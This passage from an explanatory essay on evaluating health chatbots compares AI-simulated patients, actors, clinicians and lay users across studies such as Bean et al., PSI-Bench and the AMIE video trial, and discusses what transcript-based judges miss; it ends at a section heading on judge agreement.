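Auditing real conversations can't replace simulation, because an unreleased model has no real conversations to audit, and waiting for them would expose vulnerable people to an untested system. After release, the team could test the judge directly by having clinicians score a sample of real transcripts with the same rubric. VERA-MH's judging step already runs separately from its simulator, so it could score the same transcripts.

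## Whether it matters who plays the user

Clinicians can score real transcripts as easily as simulated ones, but their scoring cannot make up for a simulated conversation that a real user would never have had. Researchers can test how much this matters by changing the simulator, keeping the cases and the system the same, and checking whether the result changes.

### Therapists and laypeople using the same app

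Symptom checkers are apps that ask about a user's symptoms and suggest possible conditions. Jungmann, Klan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, tested one called Ada on 20 textbook cases. Two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople each read the cases and answered Ada's questions, about 34 per case. The researchers then checked whether Ada's first suggestion matched the textbook's diagnosis.

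| Who answered Ada's questions | Adult cases correct | Kappa | Child and adolescent cases correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists | 79% | 0.78 | 56% | 0.53 |
| Students | 58% | 0.55 | 44% | 0.41 |
| Laypeople | 63% | 0.60 | 31% | 0.29 |

A psychotherapist who recognizes the disorder in a written case knows which details matter and what to call them. Jungmann and colleagues had expected this to help, because they thought the app knew fewer psychiatric terms than medical ones. But each group had only two people, and the therapists led by two cases out of 12 on the adult cases. One of the therapists was also the study's first author, who specializes in children and adolescents as well as adults.

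Ada's makers offer the app to the public and to professionals. If the gap is real, 79 percent is the better estimate for a therapist who wants a second opinion, and 63 percent for someone at home. Ada may be even less accurate when real patients use it. In *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders*, 49 psychotherapy outpatients used Ada, and its first suggestion matched one of their therapist's diagnoses in 51 percent of cases. This test was lenient, because patients averaged two diagnoses each and a match with any of them counted. However, real patients' problems are also less clear-cut than textbook cases, so the lower figure isn't only due to who used the app.

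Babylon, a British health company, had the same problem with a system that suggested diagnoses and advised people how urgently they needed care. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), its researchers gave the system and doctors the same cases and reported comparable accuracy. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, objected that doctors had entered the data, although the system was meant for laypeople. According to Management in Practice, they praised Babylon for publishing its work in fair detail but did not think it had shown that the chatbot was "on par" with doctors.

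IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* describes an earlier test in which Babylon used actors. The actors played patients from 102 written cases in consultations with doctors and nurses, and also used the company's symptom checker themselves. The checker was 90.2 percent accurate and the clinicians about 75 percent. Babylon's researchers acknowledged that the actors might have strayed from the script during the consultations. If they did, some of the clinicians' answers that were counted as mistakes may have been correct for the slightly different case the actor presented.

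### Members of the public using chatbots

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. Participants read a scenario, which included irrelevant details, as if it were happening to them. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

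The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked, most often a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
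|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as people who used a chatbot, and were better at naming a relevant condition. The models' results also differed more when they answered alone than when people used them. GPT-4o alone chose the right level of care in 65 percent of cases and Llama 3 in 49 percent, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Ranking the models by their own answers would have been a poor way to predict which one helped people most.

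The transcripts help explain the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Some people left out important facts. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and users later added to it in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

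The share of cases with a relevant condition fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 39 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A judge who read only the transcripts would have found a relevant condition in two-thirds of them and might have concluded that the chatbots were helping.

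Most of this problem did not appear with simulated users. They also behaved far too uniformly. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and in 26 combinations either all ten users chose the right level of care or none did. Simulated users did not find the same scenarios difficult as people did. Bean and colleagues measured this with regression slopes, where a slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for people. The slopes for the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33. The slopes for naming conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship.

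The all-or-nothing scores would have flattened the slopes for the level of care even if both groups had ranked the scenarios identically. The scoring can't explain why the slopes for naming conditions were close to zero. Each slope depends on only ten scenarios, but no slope's margin of error extended above about 0.6.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. A newer simulator with a more detailed prompt might also predict people better than this one, which was mainly instructed to use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. The human participants were also simulating patients, since they were healthy people paid £2.25 to work from a written case. Someone with real symptoms would have a stronger reason to get the answer right but no written list of facts to copy from.

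### Counselors with actors and with real clients

Trained actors know their cases better than Bean and colleagues' participants did, but researchers have rarely been able to compare them with real patients. Some of the best evidence comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Imel and colleagues (2014) measured how closely counselors followed the method with standardized patients and with real clients. Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ*, report that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.4 on average, with a range from 0.04 to 0.75. Another study they cite found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27.

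A correlation of 0.4 means that scores with actors account for about 16 percent of the variation in scores with real clients. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because a counselor's scores with two real clients would not match perfectly either. But Imel and colleagues found that scores varied much less between standardized patients than between real clients. Standardization is supposed to reduce this variation, but it means that the counselors were scored with an unusually uniform set of clients.

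Bard and colleagues compared actors with real farmers in a study of 36 Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers. Each vet had three telephone consultations with actors playing farm staff who were unsure about making a change. The vets also recorded visits to real farms. Professional coders who did not know the identities of the vets, farmers or actors scored both sets of recordings.

The vets scored lower with real farmers than with actors on empathy, on partnership and on encouraging the farmer to talk about change. Their scores were so much lower that the researchers had to reduce their thresholds for "moderate" skill to sort the vets into useful groups. But the vets ranked in a similar order in both settings, and those in the top group with actors also had real clients who talked more about change. Other differences between the settings may have affected the scores, since the vets spoke to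 the actors by telephone but visited the farmers in person, and chose which clients to record. Bard and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians sometimes exaggerate their empathy in role-plays because they know someone is assessing it.

If the same pattern holds for medical AI, a comparison that uses actors is more reliable for ranking the AI and the physicians than for measuring how good either is. For example, AMIE's treatment recommendations may be less precise for real patients than the specialists found, even if AMIE would still beat the physicians. AMIE's lead is less certain than the ranking of the vets, though, because the vets were all humans doing the same job, while an AI system and a physician may differ in how well they cope with a confused patient.

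### AI patients with every symptom

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University compared AI simulators with real people in *The Average Patient* (2026). They asked 17 language models to fill in mental health questionnaires while playing patients. The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, lists nine symptoms of depression, which respondents rate from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). For comparison, they had answers from 41,714 American adults, along with data from other questionnaires and other groups.

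They compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score. This matters because one person can score 15 mainly through insomnia and exhaustion, and another through guilt and poor concentration. A simulator that produces realistic totals may still never produce either pattern of symptoms.

| PHQ-9 answers, at totals of 15 to 24 | Real people | AI patients |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms rated "not at all" | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
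| Respondents with all of the first eight symptoms | 47–62% | 99.1–100% |

The AI patients had nearly every symptom to a middling degree. Across all the questionnaires with enough data, real people with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the AI patients. The models also overstated severity. When told that they were mildly depressed, they gave a median total score of 12, above the range of 5 to 9 for mild depression.

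The researchers explain the uniformity with what they call an information budget. Entropy, *H*, measures in bits how unpredictable something is. If Π is the persona in the prompt and *X* is the full set of answers, made up of separate answers *X*ₖ, then

*H*(*X*) ≤ *H*(Π) + Σₖ *H*(*X*ₖ | Π).

Simulated patients can therefore differ only through their personas or through variation in how the model answers the same persona. A persona that names one of four severity levels supplies at most 2 bits of entropy. The models' answers added little, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits per symptom, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. One persona's answers therefore vary no more than a random choice among 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets, while the equivalent number for real people is about 1,300 to 12,500.

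According to the formula, a longer biography should help, but only if the model uses it. The researchers tried 400 published descriptions of counseling clients, which contain enough information for every client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68 percent of the models' answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent for real people. Showing a model five real answer sheets helped more, but the AI patients still varied at most 57 percent as much as real people did.

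Another part of the study compares AI patients with people who were pretending. It uses existing data on students, some of whom had a real injury and some of whom were told to fake one for a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, the fakers answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. For the 17 models, the figure was at most 37%. The untrained fakers therefore imitated the pattern of real answers better than any of the models, though there were only 39 of them, and filling in a form is easier than holding a conversation.

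This uniformity can make a test useless. The researchers built an AI interviewer that talked with simulated patients and decided which symptoms they had. When they based the patients on real people's answers, about 19 percent of the first eight symptoms were absent, and the interviewer judged 96 to 98 percent of the symptoms correctly. An interviewer that always reported every symptom would have judged about 81 percent correctly. When the patients' prompts gave only a severity, almost no symptoms were absent, so always reporting every symptom would have worked just as well as the actual interviewer.

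The exaggerated severity also distorted the interviewer's score. The interviewer placed only 20 to 26 percent of the severity-only patients in the range named in their prompts, compared with 42 to 61 percent of those based on real answers. A developer who saw only the first figures might have tried to fix an interviewer that was mostly reporting what the patients said. Real answers also restored half to two-thirds of the variation between real people in the interviews, so they are a better basis for a scenario pack than a label such as "moderate depression".

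### Patients who talk too much and recover too fast

Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, studied the conversations themselves. They combined seven language models with two published methods for simulating patients, making 14 simulators that each played depressed patients in conversation with an AI counselor. They took the patients' profiles from existing conversations between people and compared the simulated conversations against those.

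| Patients' messages | People | AI simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Average words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Emotionally neutral messages | About 30–50% at any point | Hardly any after the first turn |
| Stuck on the problem, with little reflection | Over 40% throughout the first 16 turns | Most had moved on by about the third turn |

The simulated patients became more positive by about the fourth turn, and the main findings stayed the same when Hoang and colleagues switched to a different AI counselor. An evaluator who takes a patient's improvement as a sign of good counseling could therefore credit a chatbot for progress the simulated patient would have made anyway. The patients' long messages also give the chatbot an unfair advantage, because a patient who explains everything at once leaves it little to ask.

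Larger models were not reliably more realistic. The highest-scoring simulator used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and reached only 62 out of 100 for similarity to people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also scored higher than the larger gpt-oss-120b with both methods. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models sound too coherent and self-aware, more like a therapist than a patient.

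Twenty mental health professionals checked the rankings by reading pairs of conversations and choosing the more realistic patient. Their majority choice matched the ranking in 92 percent of pairs. The comparisons were fairly easy because the simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, yet the professionals agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.43). They described the less realistic patients as too polished and too quick to suggest solutions.

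Not all the people in the comparison conversations were real patients. Some were acting, and others were crowd workers. The results therefore show how AI simulators differ from this mixed group, and real patients could be closer to the simulators or further from them.

### When expert raters agree about an AI patient

Expert raters can agree closely when scoring AI patients that are not fully realistic. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), five experienced raters interviewed four virtual patients by voice. Each patient's prompt specified scores for ten symptoms of depression. The raters' total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.90, so about 90 percent of the variation came from real differences between the patients.

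Each rater held a separate interview, so the result suggests that the virtual patients gave all five much the same account. An actor would need careful training to do that. But the patients' intended totals ranged from 15 to 39 out of 60, which made them easy to tell apart. With so few patients and raters, the true figure could also be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.99.

The raters' totals were also about 5.8 points away from the intended ones on average, and usually too high. The intraclass correlation measures only whether the raters gave similar scores to the same patient, so it stays high even when every patient sounds more ill than intended. The raters called the dialogue realistic in 19 of 20 interviews, though one complained that a severely depressed patient talked too much.

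The written case is sometimes at fault. In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, students who assessed a moderately depressed virtual patient often reported four symptoms that the experts who wrote the case had not included. Three other experts assessed the patient using the same prompt that GPT-4 had, and all three found two of the four. A human actor working from the same case might have conveyed those two symptoms as well. A team can find such problems by asking clinicians who did not write the case to read it before any simulator plays it.

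### AMIE and seven kinds of patient

The actors in the 2025 AMIE study were unusually helpful patients. In the chest-pain chat that Tu and colleagues print, AMIE asks what the pain felt like, and the actor says it felt like pressure, then volunteers that it spread down her left arm and eased after about 20 minutes. The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were often less forthcoming.

To test whether the patient's personality affected AMIE's diagnoses, Tu and colleagues had an AI simulator play each of their 159 scenarios with seven personalities, for a total of 1,113 conversations. An automated grader then checked the diagnoses. The case, the system and the grader stayed the same across personalities, so any consistent change in accuracy came from the simulated patient.

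| Personality | AMIE's accuracy compared with the cooperative patient |
|---|---|
| Worrier | No significant difference |
| Chatty | No significant difference |
| Exaggerator | Moderately lower |
| Sensitive | Moderately lower |
| Angry and rude | Moderately lower |
| Poor English | Lower by the largest margin |

AMIE evidently coped well with irrelevant detail from the chatty patients, who wandered off topic and sometimes ignored its questions. Poor English was a more serious problem. When Tu and colleagues also accepted plausible alternative diagnoses as correct, poor English was the only patient personality that significantly lowered accuracy both for AMIE's first diagnosis and for its whole list of up to ten.

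The prompt for poor English described a patient who could not explain their condition properly and did not know the English names of most diseases. Such a patient had less to tell, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. The test included no physicians, so it doesn't show whether a human doctor would have done better with the same patients. A language model imitating someone who has just arrived in the United States may also behave very differently from a real new arrival. Tu and colleagues say that patients' language and literacy need much more research.

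### Choosing a simulator for each kind of test

AI simulators are good enough for finding faults. If a chatbot tells a simulated user with symptoms of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room, that is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the user's message. A simulated test that finds no faults is weaker evidence of safety, because vague or guarded users might have exposed faults that the articulate simulated users did not.

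A development team can also use AI simulators to compare versions of a system, as long as the versions don't differ mainly in how they question people. Suppose a new version is better at asking about chest pain at rest. A simulator that mentions the pain in its first message would make both versions look equally good, and the team might discard the improvement.

Actors are a better choice than clinicians for comparing an AI system with physicians, since they can present the same case to both and withhold facts as instructed. Clinicians are worth their higher cost when a patient's next answer depends on clinical judgment, as in the psychiatric interviews that Schmidgall and colleagues staged. They are also the right users for testing a product made for clinicians, but a poor choice for one meant for the public, because they know what to mention.

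None of these simulators can reliably predict how well members of the public will do with a chatbot. To measure that, a study needs to recruit members of the public and ask them afterwards what they think is wrong and what they plan to do. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per participant. At that rate, 100 participants would cost about £225, plus platform fees and the researchers' time. A team that relies on AI simulators could run a few of its scenarios with members of the public and check whether the same ones cause problems.

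## What a judge misses by not taking part

A judge who reads the conversation afterwards misses part of it, however realistic the simulator is. The physicians who scored the fictional chest-pain chat could not tell that the actor playing the delivery driver had become less willing to talk after the system ignored his remark about his job. His answers alone did not show whether he was holding something back or had nothing more to say.

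### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of a spoken conversation leaves out tone of voice and usually pauses. Unless the software records the time of each message, a judge reading a text chat can't tell whether a reply took a minute or came at once.

Raters can give different scores when they can't hear the conversation. *Comparison of audio vs. audio + video* cites a study by Nicolai and colleagues in which raters gave clinicians higher empathy scores from recordings than from transcripts. Adding video to the sound made no difference. *Development and Testing of a Novel Measure to Assess Fidelity of Implementation* suggests that missing sound also caused the differences between a rater who had heard recordings and two who had only transcripts. With three raters and four recordings, however, ordinary disagreement could also explain those differences.

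According to the review *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, studies consistently find that people infer someone's thoughts and feelings mainly from what the person says, and less from body language. But a user's words only help a judge with feelings the user expresses, and the driver never told the system that it had put him off.

Even a perfect recording would miss what happened only in the actor's mind, such as why the actor held a fact back, how a reply felt, and what the actor would have done next. For example, the driver might thank the system politely, close the chat and go back to carrying parcels.

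| Information | Actor in the conversation | Judge with a transcript | Judge with a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | From memory | Yes | Yes |
| Tone and pauses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Facts the patient never disclosed | Yes | Yes, by checking the scenario pack | Yes, by checking the scenario pack |
| Why the patient held them back | Yes | No | Sometimes a hint |
| How a reply felt | Yes | Only if the patient said so | Partly, from voice and face |
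| What the patient would do next | Yes | Only if the patient said so | Only if the patient said so |

### What a judge knows that the participant did not

A judge usually has the answer key, can reread the conversation, and knows how it ended. All of this helps with medical questions. Rereading, for example, shows whether the system contradicted itself.

The same information can distort a judgment about how the conversation felt. A soothing reply to a man who thinks he has heartburn may seem careless to a judge who knows he has unstable angina, even though the man found it kind. Knowing the ending can also make a judge too forgiving. If the system returns to the driver's job on the fifteenth turn, a judge may excuse it for ignoring the subject on the fourth. But the driver didn't know then that the system would return to his job, and he may have stopped confiding in it before it did.

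### Actors and observers in medical examinations

Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, compared actors' scores with observers' scores for the same OSCE station. At the University of Florida, 93 interns explained discharge instructions to a Spanish-speaking patient through a telephone interpreter. A bilingual companion was also in the room. The actors had a few minutes after each encounter to fill in a 30-item form. Two observers trained in health communication later scored the videos with the same form and instructions.

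The actors gave significantly higher scores on 21 items and the observers on one, eye contact. The other eight showed no significant difference.

| Did the intern… | Actors' average score | Observers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient to keep using nicotine patches | 67% | 16% |
| Tell her not to start smoking again | 72% | 24% |
| Explain that they were an intern or resident | 76% | 39% |
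| Treat her with courtesy and respect | 95% | 72% |
| Express understanding of her emotions | 80% | 67% |
| Listen carefully | 99% | 98% |
| Maintain eye contact while using the phone | 75% | 86% |

The widest gaps concern facts, such as whether an intern mentioned nicotine patches, and a recording is better evidence of those than memory. Unless the microphones missed something, the actors often credited interns with instructions they never gave. Wollney and colleagues suggest that 30 items were too many for the actors to remember. The actors also played the station eight to ten times a day, so they may have confused one intern with another.

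Courtesy is different, because a recording can't settle whether the patient felt respected. The Florida results are a good reason to have someone score the factual items from a recording, but they don't show that the actors were wrong about how the interns treated them.

The actors and observers also differed in two ways. The actors took part and scored from memory, while the observers were outsiders who watched videos. Wollney and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of these differences. Other studies have changed only one of the differences.

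In *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy* (2014), Wright, McKendree and colleagues had actors and clinical examiners rate the empathy of 133 British students during the same live stations. Both used a five-point scale with a written description of each point. The actors' average rating was 3.64 and the examiners' was 3.69, so the actors were not more generous. The intraclass correlation between the actors' and examiners' ratings was 0.645 overall, ranging from 0.50 for a suicide risk assessment to 0.75 for a talk about a colleague's conduct.

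The actors in *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* were much more lenient than the faculty. Across six communication stations, they gave 32 trainee doctors an average of 65.2, compared with 49.2 from specialists in the trainees' field and 53.7 from other faculty. The actors had more than six years of OSCE experience, so inexperience can't explain the gap. Wright and colleagues' actors and examiners may have agreed so well because of the written descriptions.

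The best test of taking part comes from Hamburg, because the same people scored each consultation both after taking part and after watching it on video. In *Perspective matters* (Prediger and Harendza, 2021), eight actors played patients in 208 consultations with 52 students and rated the students immediately afterward. Four months later, the actors watched the videos and rated the same consultations again, still from the patient's point of view. They gave higher scores from the video on seven of the eight questions, all except whether the student had shown sincere interest.

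The actors gave higher scores when they watched the videos than they had right after the consultation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if taking part makes people generous. Prediger and Harendza think the emotions of the role had lowered the original scores. The actors who played an angry man and a woman under stress gave lower scores on every question right after the consultation. But on whether the student used plain language, the actor who played a patient afraid of cancer changed their score least and the one who played a talkative, cooperative patient changed theirs most, which doesn't fit that explanation.

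Some changes are also suspiciously large. The average for plain language rose by 2.43 points on a five-point scale, and the average for listening by 1.68. The students' words were the same in both viewings, so the actors may have understood the questions differently the second time.

Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, looked at empathy alone. In Geneva, simulated patients gave 56 students an average of 7.41 out of 10, while an experienced communication teacher who watched the videos gave them 5.89. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.44, which rose to 0.63 when the patients and the teacher used a five-item questionnaire instead of a single number. Asking about specific behavior seems to bring the two views closer.

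The researchers also counted how often students responded to a patient's worries with words of empathy. The count correlated at 0.56 with the teacher's scores but only 0.27 with the patients'. Hepner and colleagues explain that an observer rates how well a student conveys empathy, not what it is like to receive it. The correlation with the teacher's scores may be inflated, though, because the same teacher helped code the students' behavior.

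### Scoring live and from video

If watching a video makes people stricter, that could explain much of the difference in Florida and Geneva, but direct comparisons of live and video scoring don't show a consistent effect.

| Study and measure | Live score | Video score |
|---|---|---|
| Yeates and colleagues, score out of 27 | Average difference of 0.16 between live and video | |
| Dankbaar and colleagues, checklist | 93% | 82% |
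| Dankbaar and colleagues, overall performance out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Fu and colleagues, physical examination | 14.61 | 14.45 |
| Fu and colleagues, basic clinical skills | 12.49 | 13.55 |

In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) had examiners score performances live and then again from video. To keep the two conditions similar, they had the examiners watch each video once, without pausing or rewinding. The average difference was tiny, but the margin of error extended about 1.5 points in one direction and 1.9 in the other. Students' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.43, so the true difference could still be large enough to matter to a student. A later study at two sites, *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, also supports treating the two kinds of score as equivalent.

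*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) compared live scores for 22 Dutch residents with scores from eight raters who watched the residents on video. The video raters were stricter. Dankbaar and colleagues point out that someone watching a video can't change position or ask the resident a question, and might miss a subtle check. Video raters might also feel more distant from the resident and so judge more objectively. But each resident had only one live rater, so differences between individual raters could have contributed to the gap.

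Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a video recording, video-based rating method in OSCEs*, found differences in both directions between live and video scoring in China's medical licensing examination. Video examiners could replay and zoom in, which may have exposed errors in the physical examinations. Fu and colleagues suspect that the live examiner at the basic skills station misunderstood the rules on sterile technique and repeatedly deducted points. They also cite a study by Sturpe and colleagues in which 13.3 percent of students passed live but failed on video, and 3.3 percent failed live but passed on video.

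Video may be worse for judging speech than for judging procedures. In *Exploring the Feasibility of an Examiner-Worn Neck-Mounted Camera*, examiners scored a performance live and then rescored it from the video recorded by a camera they had worn. Their two scores always matched on whether the student had placed a chest electrode correctly, but only half the time on whether the student had told the patient to relax. The speech result comes from one item in a small pilot, and a better microphone might solve the problem.

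Watching live doesn't seem to help people judge someone else's pain. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, observers' ratings correlated with the other person's own at 0.65 in live video calls and 0.64 in recordings. A good recording may therefore be nearly as useful to an outsider as being present, though the outsider doesn't feel the pain in either case.

### The video study of AMIE

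Nagda and colleagues gave their judges almost everything a recording can preserve. Their main study, published in August 2026, covered 100 scenarios in five areas: the heart and lungs, the abdomen, the head and neck, neurology and psychiatry, and muscles and joints. In ten scenarios, the patient's complaint had already gone away. Fifteen professional actors played the patients. Each scenario had one consultation with AMIE by video, one with AMIE by text chat and one with a physician by video.

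The ten physicians were all board-certified in primary care. They could see the patient but kept their own cameras off because AMIE had no face on the screen. In the video version of AMIE, one AI agent talks, another plans the consultation, and a third looks and listens for signs such as a cough or a wince. AMIE's consultations lasted 8.9 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 for the physicians.

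Afterwards, 20 other primary care physicians evaluated the consultations. For each scenario, the same evaluator scored all three consultations in random order, with access to the full scenario, the recording, the transcript and the doctor's written diagnosis and plan.

The evaluators gave AMIE 83 percent of the points on the case-specific rubrics and the physicians 68 percent. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the physicians. The gap was widest for perception and examination, where AMIE scored 74 percent and the physicians 47 percent, partly because the physicians often asked about symptoms instead of having the patient perform a movement on camera.

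The evaluators also preferred AMIE's manner, but the actors were much less sure.

| Quality | Rated by | AMIE by video | Physicians by video | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Evaluators | 82% | 71% | Yes |
| Empathy | Actors | 76% | 69% | No |
| Fostering a relationship | Evaluators | 80% | 69% | Yes |
| Building rapport | Actors | 81% | 82% | No |
| Building a partnership | Actors | 66% | 74% | No |
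| Interest in the patient as a person | Actors | 67% | 77% | No |
| Assessing the condition | Actors | 91% | 81% | Yes |
| Explaining the condition | Actors | 88% | 79% | Yes |

For questions with a five-point scale, the researchers converted the lowest rating to 0 percent and the highest to 100. The evaluators' empathy scores of 82 and 71 percent correspond to averages of about 4.3 and 3.8 out of 5. The actors answered yes or no to the questions about rapport, partnership and interest, so those percentages are the share of consultations that got a favorable answer.

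In the video study, the actors answered 26 questions about the doctor's conduct, and their ratings of AMIE and the physicians differed significantly only on the two about assessing and explaining the condition. In the earlier text study, actors had significantly favored AMIE on 25 of 26 questions. The results may differ because physicians are more used to talking with patients than typing to them, but the video study was also smaller and used a newer version of AMIE and different physicians.

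### Why the actors and evaluators differed

The actors and evaluators differed less on empathy than the significance tests suggest. Both groups scored AMIE higher, the evaluators by 11 points and the actors by 7. The researchers also adjusted their p-values for the number of questions, which made any one difference less likely to count as significant. The two groups may have had much the same opinion of AMIE's empathy.

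The actors and evaluators differed more on the relationship. The actors answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, and a simple average of the results is 90 percent for AMIE and 89 percent for the physicians. The evaluators put AMIE 11 points ahead.

Part of that gap may come from the questions. Almost every doctor greeted the patient appropriately and respected the patient's privacy, so there was little room to score higher on those questions. AMIE scored slightly higher on eight of the 11 questions. The doctors scored higher on the other three (rapport, partnership and interest in the person), where AMIE also had the most room to improve. An evaluator giving one rating for the whole relationship could reasonably have given more weight to AMIE's consistent courtesy.

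The number of cases also limits what the actors' answers can show. Suppose AMIE and the physicians each get a yes in about 80 of 100 consultations. If the answers for the same scenario are unrelated, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points. The physicians' leads of 8 and 10 points on partnership and interest may therefore be due to chance. But the actors could also have missed a real lead for AMIE almost as large as the one the evaluators reported.

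Generous scoring by the actors is an unlikely explanation, since they rated both AMIE and the physicians lower on empathy than the evaluators did. Generosity toward both would also mostly cancel out in a comparison, except on questions where nearly everyone got full marks.

A judge who doesn't take part misses the experience of being in the conversation. In interviews with seven of the actors, some said that AMIE's silences had made them wonder whether it was still connected. The evaluators heard the same silences, and some noted that they confused the patient. But an evaluator can see that the recording has several minutes left, whereas the actor didn't know whether the call had failed. The actors also missed the small talk and jokes they associated with human doctors.

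Some of what the actors said in interviews favored AMIE. They described it as unhurried and consistent, and one found some of the physicians cold. These comments fit the scores fairly well, since a system can be reliably kind without being easy to talk to.

The evaluators may also have given AMIE credit for kind words that were not a response to the patient's mood. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored only 29 percent on recognizing emotional states and expressions. A system can output "I understand how worrying this must be" without detecting whether the patient is worried. An actor playing the patient might be able to tell, but the study didn't test this.

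Other features of the study could have affected the scores of either group. AMIE's synthetic voice revealed that it was an AI, so the actors and evaluators may both have scored it according to what they expected of one. Turning off the physicians' cameras probably made it harder for them to build rapport, and the actors might have preferred the physicians more clearly if they had seen their faces. The evaluators also had the written plans, which AMIE had produced by combining several drafts, and a good plan may have improved their opinion of the conversation before it.

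Nagda and colleagues could test the effect of taking part by repeating the Hamburg experiment. A few months after their consultations, the actors would score recordings of them using the evaluators' questions. If their relationship scores moved toward the evaluators', being in the conversation would probably explain much of the gap. If the scores didn't move, the actors and the physician evaluators probably value different things.

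### How to recover some of what is lost

Recording the conversation is the easiest remedy. Sound matters most for empathy, if Nicolai and colleagues are right, and video is necessary when the system guides a physical examination. One of Nagda and colleagues' evaluators noticed that a patient moved the left knee when the right was at issue, and that AMIE didn't point this out. A transcript might not have shown the mistake. For a text chat, the software could record the time of each message and any text the user deleted before sending.

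Sound makes blinding harder. One compromise is to have one group of judges score medical content from transcripts and another score manner from recordings.

Replaying a recording helps a judge score factual items, such as whether an intern mentioned nicotine patches. For an overall impression of warmth, watching once without pausing, as Yeates and colleagues' examiners did, is closer to how the patient heard the conversation.

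An actor can report things that no recording contains. Immediately after the chat, the actor playing the driver could mark the message at which he became less willing to talk, and write down what he was holding back and what he would have done next. The form should be short, because 30 items were apparently too many to remember accurately in Florida, and actors who are improvising have even less attention to spare.

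These notes could also sway the judge. A physician who reads that the actor felt ignored will probably lower the empathy score, which would then no longer be an independent opinion. The judge should therefore score the conversation before reading the notes, then record any changes separately. The size of the changes would show how much the notes added.

Scoring one turn at a time would keep hindsight from affecting the scores. The judge would see the conversation only up to a given reply, rate that reply, and then uncover the next message. This suits questions such as whether a reply was kind or took a new symptom seriously. It doesn't work for omissions, because a question the system hasn't asked by the fourth turn may come on the tenth. It is also slow, since a conversation with 20 replies needs 20 ratings. A team could use it on a sample of conversations to find out whether knowing the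 ending changes the scores.

Judges lose less when the answer key is hidden, because they can rate empathy and clarity before they see the correct diagnosis or the doctor's written plan, and then open both to score the medical content. It is less clear whether they should see the rest of the scenario pack. A judge who knows that the driver fears losing his job can tell that the system missed a hint, but may also mark it down for missing a hint that nobody could have recognized. The judge could note any missed hints before opening the pack, and then check whether the pack explains them.

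The last remedy is to ask actors and judges only about what each can observe. To measure empathy, for example, a study can ask the judge whether the doctor expressed concern and the actor whether they felt cared for.

Actors and judges should answer a few of the same questions, with a written description of each point on the scale like the ones Wright and colleagues used. If they have no questions in common, the study team can't find out whether they disagree.

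## How far expert judges agree

In the chest-pain case, three physicians read the same transcript with the same answer key and gave different scores. A study's result is more trustworthy if another panel of experts would have reached it too. Researchers estimate how likely that is by measuring how closely their judges agree, but agreement on the same ratings can appear excellent or poor depending on the statistic they use.

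### Percent agreement and kappa

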